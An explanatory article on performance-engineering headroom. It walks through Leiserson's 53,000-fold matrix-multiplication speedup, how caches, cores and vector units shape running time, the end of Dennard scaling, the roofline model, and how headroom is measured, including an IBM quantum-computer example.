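# Performance Engineering Headroom and Accumulated Software Inefficiency

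## What determines how fast a program runs

Performance engineering is the work of changing a program so that it does the same job in less time, memory or energy on given hardware. Most programs run far below the speed that their processors allow. A program's headroom is the factor by which a programmer could still speed it up. Any figure for headroom depends on the starting point (the baseline) and the chosen ceiling, which is often the fastest rate that the hardware can reach. In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, the opening lecture of an MIT course, Leiserson (2018) makes one program more than 50,000 times faster.

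For several decades, few people needed to care how efficient their code was, because new chips arrived every couple of years and ran old programs faster. That changed around 2004, when processor clock speeds levelled off. Researchers have since asked how much faster existing software could run and why the inefficiency built up. They also disagree about whether making a program take the same steps faster counts as improving its algorithm. All of these questions depend on what happens inside a machine while a program runs.

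### Operations, peak and utilization

Three quantities fix the running time of a program:

running time = operations ÷ (peak × utilization)

The operation count is the number of arithmetic operations a method needs, regardless of the machine. Peak is the most arithmetic operations the machine can perform per second, and utilization is the share of that peak the program achieves in useful operations. Suppose a job needs 100 billion operations and the machine peaks at one trillion per second. The job takes a tenth of a second at full utilization, ten seconds at 1%, and almost seventeen minutes at 0.01%. A method that needs half the operations would halve any of these times. A machine with twice the peak would too if utilization stayed the same, but it often falls.

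The formula is true by definition, because utilization is whatever value makes it match the measured time and operation count. It is a way to account for speedups, each of which must appear as fewer operations, a higher peak or better utilization. Utilization counts only useful operations, so a processor that is always busy can still have a utilization near zero if it spends most of its effort on housekeeping.

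*The Future of Computing Performance*, a US National Research Council report (Fuller and Millett, 2011), describes the raw speed of a single processor in terms of its clock frequency, the number of machine instructions in the program and the number of instructions the processor completes per clock cycle. An instruction is the smallest command a processor carries out, such as "add these two numbers", and a cycle is one tick of the clock that keeps its circuits in step. Running time equals instructions divided by (instructions per cycle × clock frequency). IBM's Power 7 chip could complete at most six instructions per cycle and Intel's Pentium four, but on many programs such chips average slightly more than one. This is partly because a processor can overlap two instructions only if neither needs the other's result, and in ordinary code an instruction very often needs the result of the one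 before it.

### Growth and constant factors

The number of operations a job needs depends on its size. Multiplying two square tables of numbers (matrices) with n rows and n columns produces a table of n² entries. The textbook method takes n multiplications and about n additions per entry, or about 2n³ operations in total. That is about two billion operations for n = 1,000 and sixteen billion for n = 2,000, so doubling the size multiplies the work by eight.

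Computer scientists write this growth as O(n³), in big-O notation. A count f(n) is O(g(n)) if there are fixed numbers c and n₀ such that f(n) ≤ c × g(n) for every n above n₀. The definition deliberately leaves out the 2 in 2n³, because it describes how the count grows for large problems, and a constant multiplier doesn't affect that.

Such a multiplier is a constant factor, and it can matter a great deal on a real machine. If one method needs n² operations and another needs 100n, the first needs fewer for ten items (100 against 1,000). The two are equal at a hundred items, and at a million the first needs ten thousand times as many as the second. Big-O notation shows which method needs fewer operations on large enough inputs, but not the input size at which it overtakes the other. A rewrite that makes every step fifty times faster also leaves a program's Big-O unchanged, because its running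 time still grows at the same rate.

### From source code to instructions

Programmers rarely write machine instructions. They write in a language such as C, Java or Python, and other software translates or interprets their code so that the processor can run it. How it does so is one of the larger constant factors in a program's running time.

C programs are usually compiled, which means the whole program is translated into machine instructions before it runs. Python normally uses an interpreter, which reads each statement during the run, works out what it means, carries it out and records the new state before moving to the next. To add two numbers, a Python interpreter must look up both names, check what kind of value each one holds, find the matching addition routine and make room for the result. The addition itself is a single instruction. In the formula, the operation count is the same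 for both languages, but utilization is far lower for Python.

Interpreters add overhead, but Leiserson points out that they easily support features such as altering a program's code while it runs. Just-in-time compilation, which Java uses, combines interpreting and compiling. The system starts by interpreting the program, tracks how often each piece runs, and compiles the pieces that run often enough to make compiling worthwhile.

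Compilers differ among themselves too, and they improve. In 2012 Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, in *CPU DB*, a database of 790 processors from four decades, traced the scores of Libquantum, a standard test program that spends much of its time in one inner loop. Scores rose 18-fold on one and the same Intel chip design as compilers got better at that loop. (Testers often let the compiler spread such work over several cores, so some of the rise in scores of this kind may come from extra hardware in use.)

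### Cores, vector units and caches

A modern processor chip holds several cores, each of which can run its own stream of instructions. Within a core, a vector unit applies one instruction to several numbers at once, each held in a slot called a lane. Writing or compiling a program to use these instructions is called vectorization. A machine's peak speed is the number of cores times the operations each core can do per cycle times the clock rate. Leiserson's test machine has two chips with nine cores each and a clock rate of 2.9 billion cycles per second. Each core has two vector units with four lanes each, and each lane can do a multiplication and an addition per cycle, so a core can do 16 operations per cycle. The machine's peak is therefore about 836 billion operations per second. Graphics processors (GPUs) take the same approach much further, and in 2011 Fuller and Millett put their arithmetic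 capacity at ten or more times that of a general-purpose chip.

A core can compute only on values in its registers, a few storage slots inside the core, so it must first fetch any other data from memory. Main memory sits on separate chips and is slow to respond, so designers place caches between it and the core. Caches are small, fast memories that hold recently used data. The table shows how much the delay increases from one level to the next on Leiserson's machine, with the last column giving the delay in clock cycles.

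| Level | Size | Delay | Cycles at 2.9 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 data cache (per core) | 32 KB | 2 ns | about 6 |
| Level-2 cache (per core) | 256 KB | 4 ns | about 12 |
| Level-3 cache (shared by a chip's cores) | 25 MB | 12 ns | about 35 |
| Main memory | 60 GB | 50 ns | about 145 |

One fetch from main memory takes 145 cycles, in which a core running at peak could do about 2,300 operations. A program that waits for memory at every step will therefore use very little of the core's capacity, however efficient its arithmetic.

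Caches help because most programs reuse the same data or move on to data stored next to it. Memory delivers data in blocks called cache lines, which on this machine hold 64 bytes, enough for eight double-precision numbers. A program that reads its data in order uses all eight numbers from each slow fetch, while one that reads from scattered locations may use only one. This difference alone can make one program several times faster than another that performs the same number of operations.

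Better memory chips have not closed the gap. According to course slides from Simon Fraser University, the capacity of memory chips grew 128-fold between 1999 and 2017, and their bandwidth, the amount of data they deliver per second, grew 20-fold. Latency, the wait before the first data arrive, improved only 1.3-fold. A processor with a faster clock therefore loses more cycles during each wait. Danowitz and colleagues use the rule of thumb that the rate of cache misses falls with the square root of the cache's size. By that rule, a designer who doubles the clock speed needs four times the cache to keep the share of time lost to waiting from rising.

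### Amdahl's law

Most improvements reach only part of a program. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the whole. If a change speeds up a share P of the running time by a factor N, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − P) + P/N)

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds on one core, and 90 of those seconds are spent on work that a programmer can divide among cores. With ten cores, those 90 seconds shrink to nine, so the program takes 19 seconds and runs 5.3 times faster. With a hundred cores, it takes 10.9 seconds and runs 9.2 times faster. No number of cores can make it more than ten times faster, because the other ten seconds of work can't be divided. If only 80% of the work could be divided, the limit would be five times.

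Amdahl's law is usually quoted for parallel computing, but it applies to any partial improvement. If a program spends half its time waiting for memory, infinitely fast arithmetic would make it at most twice as fast. Parallel programs tend to speed up less than the formula predicts because cores must exchange data and compete for shared cache. The limit applies to finishing one fixed job sooner. A web server with thousands of unrelated requests can use more cores to serve more people per second, even though no single request finishes earlier.

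### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Moore's law is about the number of transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at the chipmaker Fairchild, observed that the number of components at which a chip was cheapest per component had been doubling roughly every year, and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. The doubling later slowed to about every two years, according to MIT CSAIL's *if transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*. Moore's observation doesn't imply that computers keep getting faster, though people often use the phrase to mean that. More transistors make a chip faster only if it can run them all, and run them quickly, without overheating.

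For about thirty years it could, thanks to a regularity that the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues described in 1974. Shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k, lower its voltage by the same factor, and it switches k times faster while the heat per unit of chip area stays constant. The reasoning is short. Heat per area is proportional to

switches per area × capacitance × clock frequency × voltage²

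where capacitance measures the charge that each switching takes. From one chip generation to the next k was typically 1.4. The same area then holds twice as many switches, each with 1/1.4 of the capacitance, at 1.4 times the clock frequency and half the squared voltage. The product of 2, 1/1.4, 1.4 and 1/2 is exactly one. So each generation brought twice the transistors and a clock 40% faster for the same heat, and an unchanged program sped up with the clock. Leiserson compares two Apple computers of similar price: the Apple II of 1977 ran at 1 megahertz and the Power Macintosh G5 of 2004 at 1,800.

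### Why clock speeds stalled

Danowitz and colleagues found that even when scaling was going well, voltage fell more slowly than the theory predicted, only with about the square root of transistor size. Clock frequencies meanwhile rose much faster than transistor switching speeds, because designers split the handling of each instruction into ever shorter stages, from two in Intel's 80386 of 1985 to more than thirty in a late Pentium 4. If frequency had risen only as fast as switching speed, the processors of 2012 would have run at about 500 megahertz. Both trends made chips hotter, and power per unit of area rose more than 32-fold from the 80386 to the chips of 2005. Fuller and Millett put the physical limit of air cooling at about 130 watts per chip, and by the early 2000s the fastest chips were close to it.

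At that point voltage almost stopped falling. A transistor needs a certain voltage to turn off fully, and below that it leaks current constantly. Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* calculates the effect on clock speed. Each new generation used to have twice as many transistors and get 2.8 times as many switching events from each unit of energy, so the clock could run 1.4 times faster at the same power. More recently, the number of switching events per unit of energy only doubled, which was just enough to run twice as many transistors at the same clock speed.

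Accounts differ somewhat on when clock frequencies stopped rising. Fuller and Millett choose 2004, while data from Danowitz and colleagues show frequencies flat from about 2000 and chips reaching the power limit by roughly 2005. Single-core performance still improved after frequencies levelled off. Speed on standard single-core tests had grown by more than 50% a year until 2004, and Fuller and Millett expected it only to about double each decade afterwards. In 2012, Danowitz and colleagues still found that each new design did somewhat more per core at equal frequency and cache size.

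### Gains that old code does not collect

As transistor counts kept growing, manufacturers used the new transistors to add cores, because making a single core faster increases its power consumption disproportionately. Across Intel's designs from the i486 to the Pentium 4, power consumption rose in proportion to performance raised to the exponent 1.73, once Fuller and Millett exclude improvements in manufacturing. At that rate, doubling the speed of one core takes about 3.3 times the power, whereas adding a second core takes twice the power and also doubles the output for work that divides cleanly.

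A program written as one sequence of steps runs on one core, and having fifteen more cores idle beside it doesn't make it faster. Herb Sutter warned programmers of this in 2005 in *A Fundamental Turn Toward Concurrency in Software*, published in the magazine Dr. Dobb's, writing that their "free lunch will soon be over". According to Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore’s Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, processor throughput grew about a million-fold over forty years. Clock speed rose from 3 megahertz to 4 gigahertz, overlapping of instructions contributed a factor of 10 to 20, wider data paths about 4, and multiple cores about 32. An old sequential program benefits from the faster clock and the overlapping without any change, but not from the multiple cores.

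Vector units are a milder case of the same problem. Compilers can vectorize simple loops automatically, but Leiserson notes that by default they are conservative about using the newest vector instructions, since many machines in use lack them. A program compiled before those instructions existed cannot use them until a programmer recompiles it with the right settings, and often rearranges its loops and data. This is part of why *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) looks to software for future gains. On the 18-core machine above, a program that runs on one core without vector instructions uses one eighteenth of the cores and a quarter of the lanes. Its utilization cannot exceed 1/72, about 1.4% of peak, even if it never waits for memory.

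## One program made 50,000 times faster

Leiserson's lecture applies these ideas to a short program that multiplies two matrices, A and B, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The entry in row i and column j of the result, C, is the sum of A(i, k) × B(k, j) over all 4,096 values of k. With n = 4,096, the textbook method takes 2n³ = 2³⁷ operations, or about 137 billion. The test machine is the 18-core computer from the previous section, with a peak of 836 billion operations per second. At that rate the job would take 0.16 seconds.

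Leiserson starts from a plain Python program, changes it nine times and times every version.

| Version | Time (s) | Gain over previous version | Gain over Python | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | 1 | 0.0008% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 9 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 18 | 0.014% |
| Reordered loops | 178 | 6.5 | 118 | 0.09% |
| Compiler flags | 54.6 | 3.3 | 385 | 0.3% |
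| Parallel loops | 3.04 | 18.0 | 6,921 | 5.4% |
| Tiling | 1.79 | 1.7 | 11,772 | 9.2% |
| Divide-and-conquer | 1.30 | 1.4 | 16,197 | 12.6% |
| Compiler vectorization | 0.70 | 1.9 | 30,272 | 23.5% |
| Hand-written vector instructions | 0.39 | 1.8 | 53,292 | 42% |

All ten versions perform the same 2³⁷ multiplications and additions. Leiserson deliberately leaves out methods that need fewer, of which Strassen's algorithm is the best known. The machine and its peak performance also stay the same, so the entire speedup comes from higher utilization.

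### From Python to C

The Python program consists of three nested loops, which go through the rows i, the columns j and the values of k, from outermost to innermost. A single line in the innermost loop multiplies two numbers and adds the product to an entry of C. The program runs for almost six hours, or about 890 clock cycles for each multiply-and-add, whereas a core at peak completes eight of them per cycle. Nearly all of the 890 cycles go to interpreter overhead.

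The Java and C programs contain the same three loops, almost line for line. The Java program, with its just-in-time compiler, takes about 100 cycles per multiply-and-add, and the C program takes about 49.

A Python programmer would normally call a library routine for this job, as Leiserson points out in the recorded lecture *Introduction and Matrix Multiplication*. The six-hour baseline is therefore slower than normal practice, which makes the speedup look larger. Leiserson keeps the hand-written loops because some problems have no ready-made routine, and because somebody has to write the routines.

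### The order of the loops

The three loops can be nested in six orders. All six give the correct result because they add the same products to the same entries, but the slowest takes 17 times as long as the fastest. Leiserson also ran each one through Cachegrind, a tool that simulates a machine's caches, to measure how often the program failed to find data in the last-level cache.

| Loop order (outer to inner) | Time (s) | Last-level cache miss rate |
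|---|---|---|
| i, j, k (original) | 1,156 | 7.7% |
| i, k, j | 178 | 1.0% |
| j, i, k | 1,081 | 8.6% |
| j, k, i | 3,057 | 15.4% |
| k, i, j | 179 | 1.0% |
| k, j, i | 3,033 | 15.4% |

The explanation is that C stores a matrix row by row, with each row directly after the previous one in memory. Neighbours in a row are therefore 8 bytes apart, while neighbours in a column are a whole row apart, which is 4,096 numbers or 32 KB. Each matrix is 128 MB, far larger than the 25 MB level-3 cache, so the program must repeatedly fetch data from main memory.

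In the original order, k changes fastest. The entry of C stays the same throughout the inner loop, and the program reads A along a row, so each 64-byte cache line supplies the numbers for eight steps. But it reads B down a column, so every step needs a new cache line and uses only one of its eight numbers. The program needs the other seven for the next seven columns, but by the time it starts the next one, it has fetched about 4,096 other lines. These lines total 256 KB, eight times the capacity of the level-1 cache and equal to that of the level-2 cache, so they have pushed out most of the earlier ones.

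Swapping the two inner loops fixes this. With j changing fastest, A's entry stays the same while the program moves along a row of B and a row of C, and it uses all eight numbers in each line. The worst orders have i in the innermost loop. The program then runs down columns in both A and C, which makes two scattered accesses per step instead of one, and the miss rate is exactly twice that of the original order. (Fortran stores matrices column by column, so there the orders with i innermost should be the fast ones.)

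### Compiler flags

Up to this point the C compiler has translated the program more or less literally. An optimizing compiler can keep a value in a register instead of writing it to memory and reading it back at every step. Clang, the compiler in the demonstration, has several levels of optimization, which the programmer selects with a flag. The reordered program takes 177.5 seconds without optimization, 66.2 at level 1, 54.6 at level 2 and 55.6 at level 3. Level 3 applies more optimizations than level 2 and usually produces faster programs, but its optimizations are based on rules of thumb, and here level 2 is slightly faster.

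From optimization level 2 upwards, Clang also uses vector instructions where it can. *Writing Fast Task-Parallel Code Using OpenCilk* (Schardl, 2024) reproduces the compiler's report on this loop, which shows that Clang used vectors of two numbers on hardware with room for four. Some of the gain in this step may therefore come from the vector units, which Leiserson covers properly only at the end.

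### Eighteen cores

The program is now 385 times faster than in Python and still reaches only 0.3% of peak, in part because 17 of the 18 cores are idle. To use them, Leiserson turns to Cilk, an extension of C that lets a programmer mark a loop whose rounds may run at the same time. Cilk's scheduler spreads the rounds over the cores while the program runs. A core with nothing left to do picks another core at random and takes over some of its waiting work. Schardl gives the expected running time on P cores as approximately

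T₁/P + O(T∞)

where T₁ is the time that all the work would take on one core and T∞ is the time for the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. If that chain is short compared with each core's share of the work, P cores make the program almost P times faster. In matrix multiplication no row of C depends on any other row, so the chain is very short. Eighteen cores give a speedup of 17.97. Both lecturers caution that code is rarely this easy to parallelize.

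The programmer still has to choose the right loop to run in parallel. Marking the outer loop divides the work among the cores in 4,096 large jobs, one for each row of C, and in Leiserson's comparison the program finished in 3.18 seconds. With only the innermost loop marked, the program hands out and collects work 16.8 million times, in batches of just 4,096 multiply-and-adds. That took 532 seconds, almost ten times as long as on a single core. With both loops marked, it took 10.6 seconds. The loop over k is unsuitable because its rounds all add to the same entries of C, and if two cores update one entry at once, one of the additions can get lost.

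### Tiling

At 5.4% of peak, the program still fetches far more data than it needs to. To compute one row of C, it writes 4,096 results, reads 4,096 numbers from A and reads all 16,777,216 numbers in B, for a total of 16,785,408 memory accesses. Since B is too large for the caches, the program must fetch all of it again for the next row. B fills about 2.1 million cache lines, so 4,096 passes over it require 8.6 billion fetches. Leiserson's measurements match this figure, with 8.6 billion last-level cache misses for the parallel program.

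Suppose the program instead computes a block of 64 × 64 entries, which also gives 4,096 results and takes just as much arithmetic. It needs only 64 rows of A, which hold 262,144 numbers, and 64 columns of B, which hold another 262,144. With the 4,096 writes, the total is 528,384 accesses, about 32 times fewer. The total falls because the program reuses each number from A for 64 columns of the block and each number from B for 64 rows, provided that the numbers stay in the cache long enough.

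This technique is known as tiling. The program cuts all three matrices into square tiles and multiplies them tile by tile, which takes six nested loops in place of three. (Whether that makes it a different algorithm is a matter of definition, and a later section takes it up.) Leiserson found the best tile size by trial:

| Tile size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (s) | 6.74 | 2.76 | 2.49 | 1.74 | 2.33 | 2.13 |

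Cache capacity explains fairly well why 32 × 32 tiles were fastest. Three of them occupy 24 KB and fit into the 32 KB level-1 cache, while three 64 × 64 tiles occupy 96 KB, which is too large. But capacity doesn't explain why 128 × 128 tiles were faster than 64 × 64 tiles. A student in the recorded lecture suggested calculating the best tile size from the cache size, and Leiserson replied that a programmer can't know what else is in the cache.

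Tiling removes 95% of last-level cache misses but reduces the running time by only 41%. By Amdahl's law, this suggests that the program previously spent a little under half its time waiting for main memory. The rest went to work inside the cores and to accessing the nearer caches, which tiling at a single size helps less.

### Divide-and-conquer

The machine has three levels of cache, and the ideal tile size differs for each. Tiling for two levels takes nine nested loops, and a programmer has to tune the two tile sizes together by trying combinations. Tiling for all three levels would take twelve loops.

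Recursion avoids this. The program splits each matrix into four quarters. Each quarter of C is then the sum of two products of quarters, for example

C₀₀ = A₀₀B₀₀ + A₀₁B₁₀

so the whole job becomes eight multiplications of half the size. The program treats each of these in the same way, splitting again and again. The operation count stays the same, because eight products of size n/2 take 8 × 2(n/2)³ = 2n³ operations. Four of the eight can run in parallel, since they belong to different quarters of C, and the other four follow. As the blocks keep halving, they eventually fit into the level-3 cache, then into level 2 and then into level 1, and nobody has to tell the program how large these caches are.

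Leiserson's first attempt took 93.9 seconds, about 50 times as long as the tiled version. It used the caches very well, but it kept splitting until each block was a single number, and because every split involves a function call, the program spent its time on calls instead of arithmetic. Stopping the splitting at a threshold and multiplying the remaining small blocks with ordinary loops fixed this. A threshold of 32 gave the best time, 1.30 seconds, while 8 and 16 were nearly as good at 1.34. Misses in the last-level cache fell to 64 million, from 416 million with tiling.

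### Vector instructions

Two flags let Clang use vector instructions more freely. One permits every instruction that the current machine supports. The other lets the compiler rearrange arithmetic, which it doesn't do by default because computers round after each step, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in the last digits. With this flag, the output may not exactly match the slower version's. Using both flags cuts the time from 1.30 to 0.70 seconds.

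For the final step, Leiserson writes the vector instructions by hand using Intel's AVX intrinsics. This version also rearranges the data in memory and has a new routine for the small blocks. The lecture omits the details, but *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023) explains them.

The program's speed depends mainly on how often it moves data between the registers and the cache. In an example with blocks of 16 × 16 numbers and vectors of four, the compiler's code computes one row of the block at a time. For each of the 16 values of k, it loads one number from A, four vectors from B and four vectors from C, then stores the four updated vectors of C. That makes 13 transfers per value of k and 208 for the 16 results in the row.

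The hand-written code computes a 4 × 4 square of C instead, which is also 16 results. It keeps these in four vector registers until the square is finished. For each k, it loads one vector from B and four single numbers from A, copying each number into all the lanes of a register. This comes to 5 × 16 = 80 transfers, plus four loads and four stores for C, or 88 in total. This works like tiling, with the registers as one more, very fast cache.

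Schardl adds a second improvement. Before multiplying a block, the program copies the relevant parts of A and B into small buffers, arranged in the order the inner loop will read them. For a block of size S, copying takes work proportional to S² and multiplication takes work proportional to S³, so copying should add little to the running time. But once the multiplication was fast enough, Schardl found that copying took a noticeable share of the time and reorganized the blocks so that the program could refill the buffers less often.

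Schardl wrote another version that loads whole vectors from A too, then shuffles the numbers within the registers to form the products it needs. It cut loads from the level-1 cache by half, from 5.3 to 2.5 billion, and executed slightly fewer instructions, but the time rose from 0.052 to 0.063 seconds on the newer machine used for this test. On that chip, every shuffle has to go through a part of the core that also performs multiply-and-adds, so the shuffles delayed the arithmetic.

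### Intel's library and the remaining gap

The last version runs in 0.39 seconds, about 2.4 times the 0.16 seconds that the machine would need at peak. That factor of 2.4 is its remaining headroom, though no real program quite reaches peak.

Intel sells processors partly on how fast they multiply matrices, and its engineers maintain a routine for this in the Math Kernel Library (MKL). In Leiserson's test the library took 0.41 seconds, slightly longer than the hand-written version. But each test program performed only one multiplication, and Schardl later found that the first call to the library is slower than the ones that follow. On repeated calls the library takes about 0.30 seconds, or roughly 55% of peak, while the hand-written version stays at about 0.39. A further speedup of at least 1.3 times was therefore possible on the same machine. The library is also more general, since the hand-written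 version works only for sizes that are powers of two. Leiserson says that Intel's library is faster on other sizes.

Schardl then repeated the test on a newer machine with 48 cores, vectors twice as wide and a peak of 4,608 billion operations per second, 5.5 times that of the old one. The divide-and-conquer version's time fell only from 1.30 to 1.09 seconds, so its utilization dropped from 12.6% to 2.7% of peak. Letting the compiler use the wider vectors cut the time only to 0.82 seconds. The hand-written version from the lecture, which was tuned for the old machine, took about 0.12 seconds. A new version that Schardl tuned for the newer machine took less than half as long, 0.052 seconds, and reached 58% of peak.

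Schardl's new version was faster than the current Intel library on 48 cores (0.052 seconds against 0.061) but slower on the 24 cores of a single chip (0.092 against 0.082). The library computes small blocks the same way but divides the matrices differently, and it includes instructions that request data from memory shortly before the program needs them. In Schardl's experience, such instructions can improve speed by a few percent if a programmer places them carefully, but they reduce it otherwise.

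### Where the factor of 50,000 comes from

The individual gains multiply, and they fall into four groups.

| Source | Steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Language and compiler | Python to Java to C, compiler flags | 59 |
| Memory | Loop order, tiling, divide-and-conquer | 15 |
| Cores | Parallel loops | 18 |
| Vector units | Compiler vectorization, hand-written instructions | 3.3 |

No single source accounts for most of the speedup. Without the work on memory, for example, the program would be about 3,500 times faster instead of 53,292, assuming the other gains stayed the same. Those gains would probably change too, because each depends on the steps before it. Faster arithmetic does little for a program that is waiting for data, so vector instructions would have helped less if they had come first. The groups also overlap, since the compiler flags add some vector instructions and the last step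 includes changes to the memory layout.

Unlike the other steps, using 18 cores gives the user the answer sooner without reducing the machine's work. Before this step, one core worked for 54.6 seconds. Afterwards, 18 cores worked for 3.04 seconds each, for a total of 54.7 seconds of processor time. If the other 17 cores had been busy with something else, parallelizing would not have helped. Measured in processor time, the improvement from the first version to the last is about 3,000-fold.

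In their 2020 article in *Science*, Leiserson and colleagues report a larger speedup for the same job, about 62,800 times. According to a summary on besthub.dev, their Python program took seven hours and their fastest version took 0.41 seconds. That is slightly slower than the lecture's fastest version, so the larger speedup comes from a slower Python program at the start. Their sequence is also shorter, going from Python to Java, C, parallelism, better use of the caches, vectorization and AVX instructions, without separate stages for loop order and compiler flags.

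Large gains are possible even when the original program is written in a fast language. Algorithmica's *Matrix Multiplication* starts with a C++ program that the compiler has already optimized for the machine it runs on. This program takes 16.7 seconds to multiply two 1,920 × 1,920 matrices. The final version is about 50 times faster, on a par with professional libraries. However, the original program does use a cache-unfriendly loop order, in which the inner loop runs down the columns of the second matrix.

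Leiserson tells the students not to expect gains of this size elsewhere. The 2025 edition of Leiserson's lecture states that "Matrix Multiplication is an exception", and its slides add that other programs tend to have less headroom and a better baseline. The structure of the problem explains a good deal of this. The three matrices contain about 50 million numbers and the job takes 137 billion operations, or some 2,700 for each number. A program can therefore fetch a number once and use it many times, which makes tiling worthwhile. A program that adds up a long list uses each number only once, so it has to fetch the whole list however the work is arranged. Matrix multiplication is also regular. The numbers needed at each step are fixed in advance, and almost every product is independent of the others. A program that follows links from one record to the next, or that has to decide at each step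 what to do, can make much less use of vector units and extra cores.

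## How to measure headroom, and how much ordinary programs have

The matrix program became 53,292 times faster, but its headroom at the start was larger, because even the final version ran below the machine's limit. Headroom is a ratio of two running times:

headroom = running time of the baseline ÷ running time at the ceiling

Both times must be for the same hardware and output. The table gives the headroom of five versions of the program under two ceilings, the machine's peak and the 0.30 seconds that Intel's library takes on repeated calls.

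| Baseline | Time (s) | Headroom to peak (0.16 s) | Headroom to Intel's library (0.30 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python loops | 21,042 | 128,000 | 70,000 |
| C loops | 1,156 | 7,000 | 3,900 |
| C, reordered loops and compiler flags | 54.6 | 330 | 180 |
| Hand-written vector instructions | 0.39 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Intel's library | 0.30 | 1.8 | 1 |

Most Python programmers would call a library and so start from the last row, where the headroom to peak is 1.8 instead of 128,000, on the same machine and for the same result.

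Keeping the hardware fixed also means deciding how much of it the program may use. The peak in the table assumes the program can use all 18 cores. If other programs keep 17 of them busy, the best possible time rises from 0.16 to about 3 seconds, and the headroom of the third version falls from 330 to 18.

The output has to stay fixed when measuring headroom because programmers can often trade accuracy for speed. Switching from eight-byte to four-byte numbers doubles how many a vector unit can process at once and halves the data to fetch, but loses about nine decimal digits of precision. The faster program still does the same job only if the user doesn't need those digits.

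### Peak arithmetic and memory bandwidth

No program can exceed the peak, which makes it a safe ceiling, but for many programs it is far too high. A program that does little arithmetic on each number it fetches spends its time waiting for memory, however well a programmer tunes it. Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline*, combine the two limits in one formula:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak) and (memory bandwidth × operational intensity)

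Operational intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte moved between the caches and main memory. On a graph of speed against intensity, the memory limit is a rising line that meets the flat line of peak speed, hence the name "roofline".

One of their machines has two dual-core AMD Opteron chips. It can perform 17.6 billion operations per second, and its memory can deliver 15 billion bytes per second. Suppose it simulates heat spreading through a block of material, updating each point of a three-dimensional grid from its six neighbours. Each update takes 8 operations and 24 bytes of memory traffic, an intensity of one third of an operation per byte. The memory limit is therefore 15 × 1/3 = 5 billion operations per second, or 28% of peak. A version that reaches 4 billion has a headroom of 4.4 times relative to the peak but only 1.25 times relative to the roofline.

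The two limits are equal at 17.6 ÷ 15, or about 1.2 operations per byte. Above that intensity, the peak is the lower limit. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices could in principle reach 341 operations per byte if each matrix moved between memory and the caches only once, so the peak is the right limit to use for this job.

Williams and colleagues tested the model on four programs and four newer machines. One program multiplies a sparse matrix, which is mostly zeros, by a list of numbers. Ordinary versions often run below 10% of peak on a single processor. The table shows how close the tuned version came to each limit.

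| Machine | Share of peak arithmetic | Share of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon | 4% | 99% |
| AMD Opteron X4 | 6% | 95% |
| Sun UltraSPARC T2+ | 38% | 79% |
| IBM Cell | 40% | 99% |

The program on the Xeon had almost no headroom left, because it was already using nearly all the bandwidth the memory could supply. Measuring by share of peak would still have given a headroom of 27.

A programmer can sometimes raise the memory limit by changing the program. Storing the sparse matrix in small blocks increased the computation's intensity from 0.17 to 0.25 operations per byte, which raises the attainable speed by about half. The roofline is therefore the limit for a program with a given amount of memory traffic, and a different program for the same task may have a higher limit.

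Reaching the roofline also takes work. On the older Opteron machine, a program that reads its data in order gets 2.7 billion bytes per second from memory. To get the full 15 billion, the programmer must also keep each chip's data in the memory attached to that chip and request data before the program needs it.

New hardware can lower a program's utilization without making the program worse. The Opteron X4 has slightly more than four times the peak of its predecessor but the same memory bandwidth. A program whose intensity is below one operation per byte runs no faster on it, so its share of peak falls to about a quarter of what it was. *Myths and Legends in High-Performance Computing* (Matsuoka, Domke and colleagues, 2023) reports that memory bandwidth limits most workloads on supercomputers. It also describes a class of programs that wait on memory latency, for which both limits in the roofline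 formula are too optimistic.

### The best known version

When the hardware limits are too high to be informative, the fastest existing program can serve as the ceiling. This ceiling is known to be attainable, but it gives only a minimum for the headroom because someone may still write a faster program. On the 48-core machine, for example, the fastest program for matrix multiplication was the Intel library, at 0.061 seconds, until Schardl wrote a version that took 0.052 seconds.

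Most programs have neither kind of ceiling. Peak is of little use for a web browser or an accounting system, which do little arithmetic and mostly compare, copy and look things up. One could count those steps instead, as Williams and colleagues do for a program that only moves data, but for most jobs nobody knows how many steps are required. Even for matrix multiplication, 2n³ is the operation count for one method, and Strassen's algorithm needs fewer.

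Most software also has no best known version, because nobody has paid an expert to rewrite it purely for speed. It is often unclear what the rewrite would have to do. A matrix product has one correct answer, but people disagree about which of a word processor's thousands of features it needs.

### A quantum computer with a known ceiling

A quantum computer is one of the few whole systems whose performance ceiling engineers can calculate. It runs circuits, which are sequences of operations on qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Ordinary computers and control electronics prepare each circuit, send it to the quantum processor and collect the results. *CLOPS* (Wack, 2026) measures how many layers of a circuit IBM's machines execute per second, where a layer is a set of operations that run in parallel. The standard test uses 100 qubits and 100-layer circuits, and runs each circuit 100 times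 before changing its settings.

In March 2025, the processor needed about 12 microseconds to run a circuit's operations, 12 to prepare and measure the qubits, and a 250-microsecond pause before the next circuit. At 274 microseconds per circuit, it could run at most about 3,650 circuits, or 365,000 layers, per second, however good the software was. The system reached 250,000 layers per second, or 68% of this ceiling. By November 2025, better software and control systems had raised this to 330,000, or 90%, with no change in the device's speed. This cut the headroom from 1.46 to 1.11.

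The headroom was much larger in June 2022, when the system executed 950 layers per second, about 1% of what the device of that time allowed. The software recompiled each circuit whenever its settings changed, and the quantum processor was idle most of the time. IBM's engineers then changed the software to compile each circuit once and only insert the new settings. According to Wack, improvements to software and control systems, of which this one contributed the most, sped up the system by a factor of about 60 by March 2025, and improvements to the device contributed a further factor of 4.

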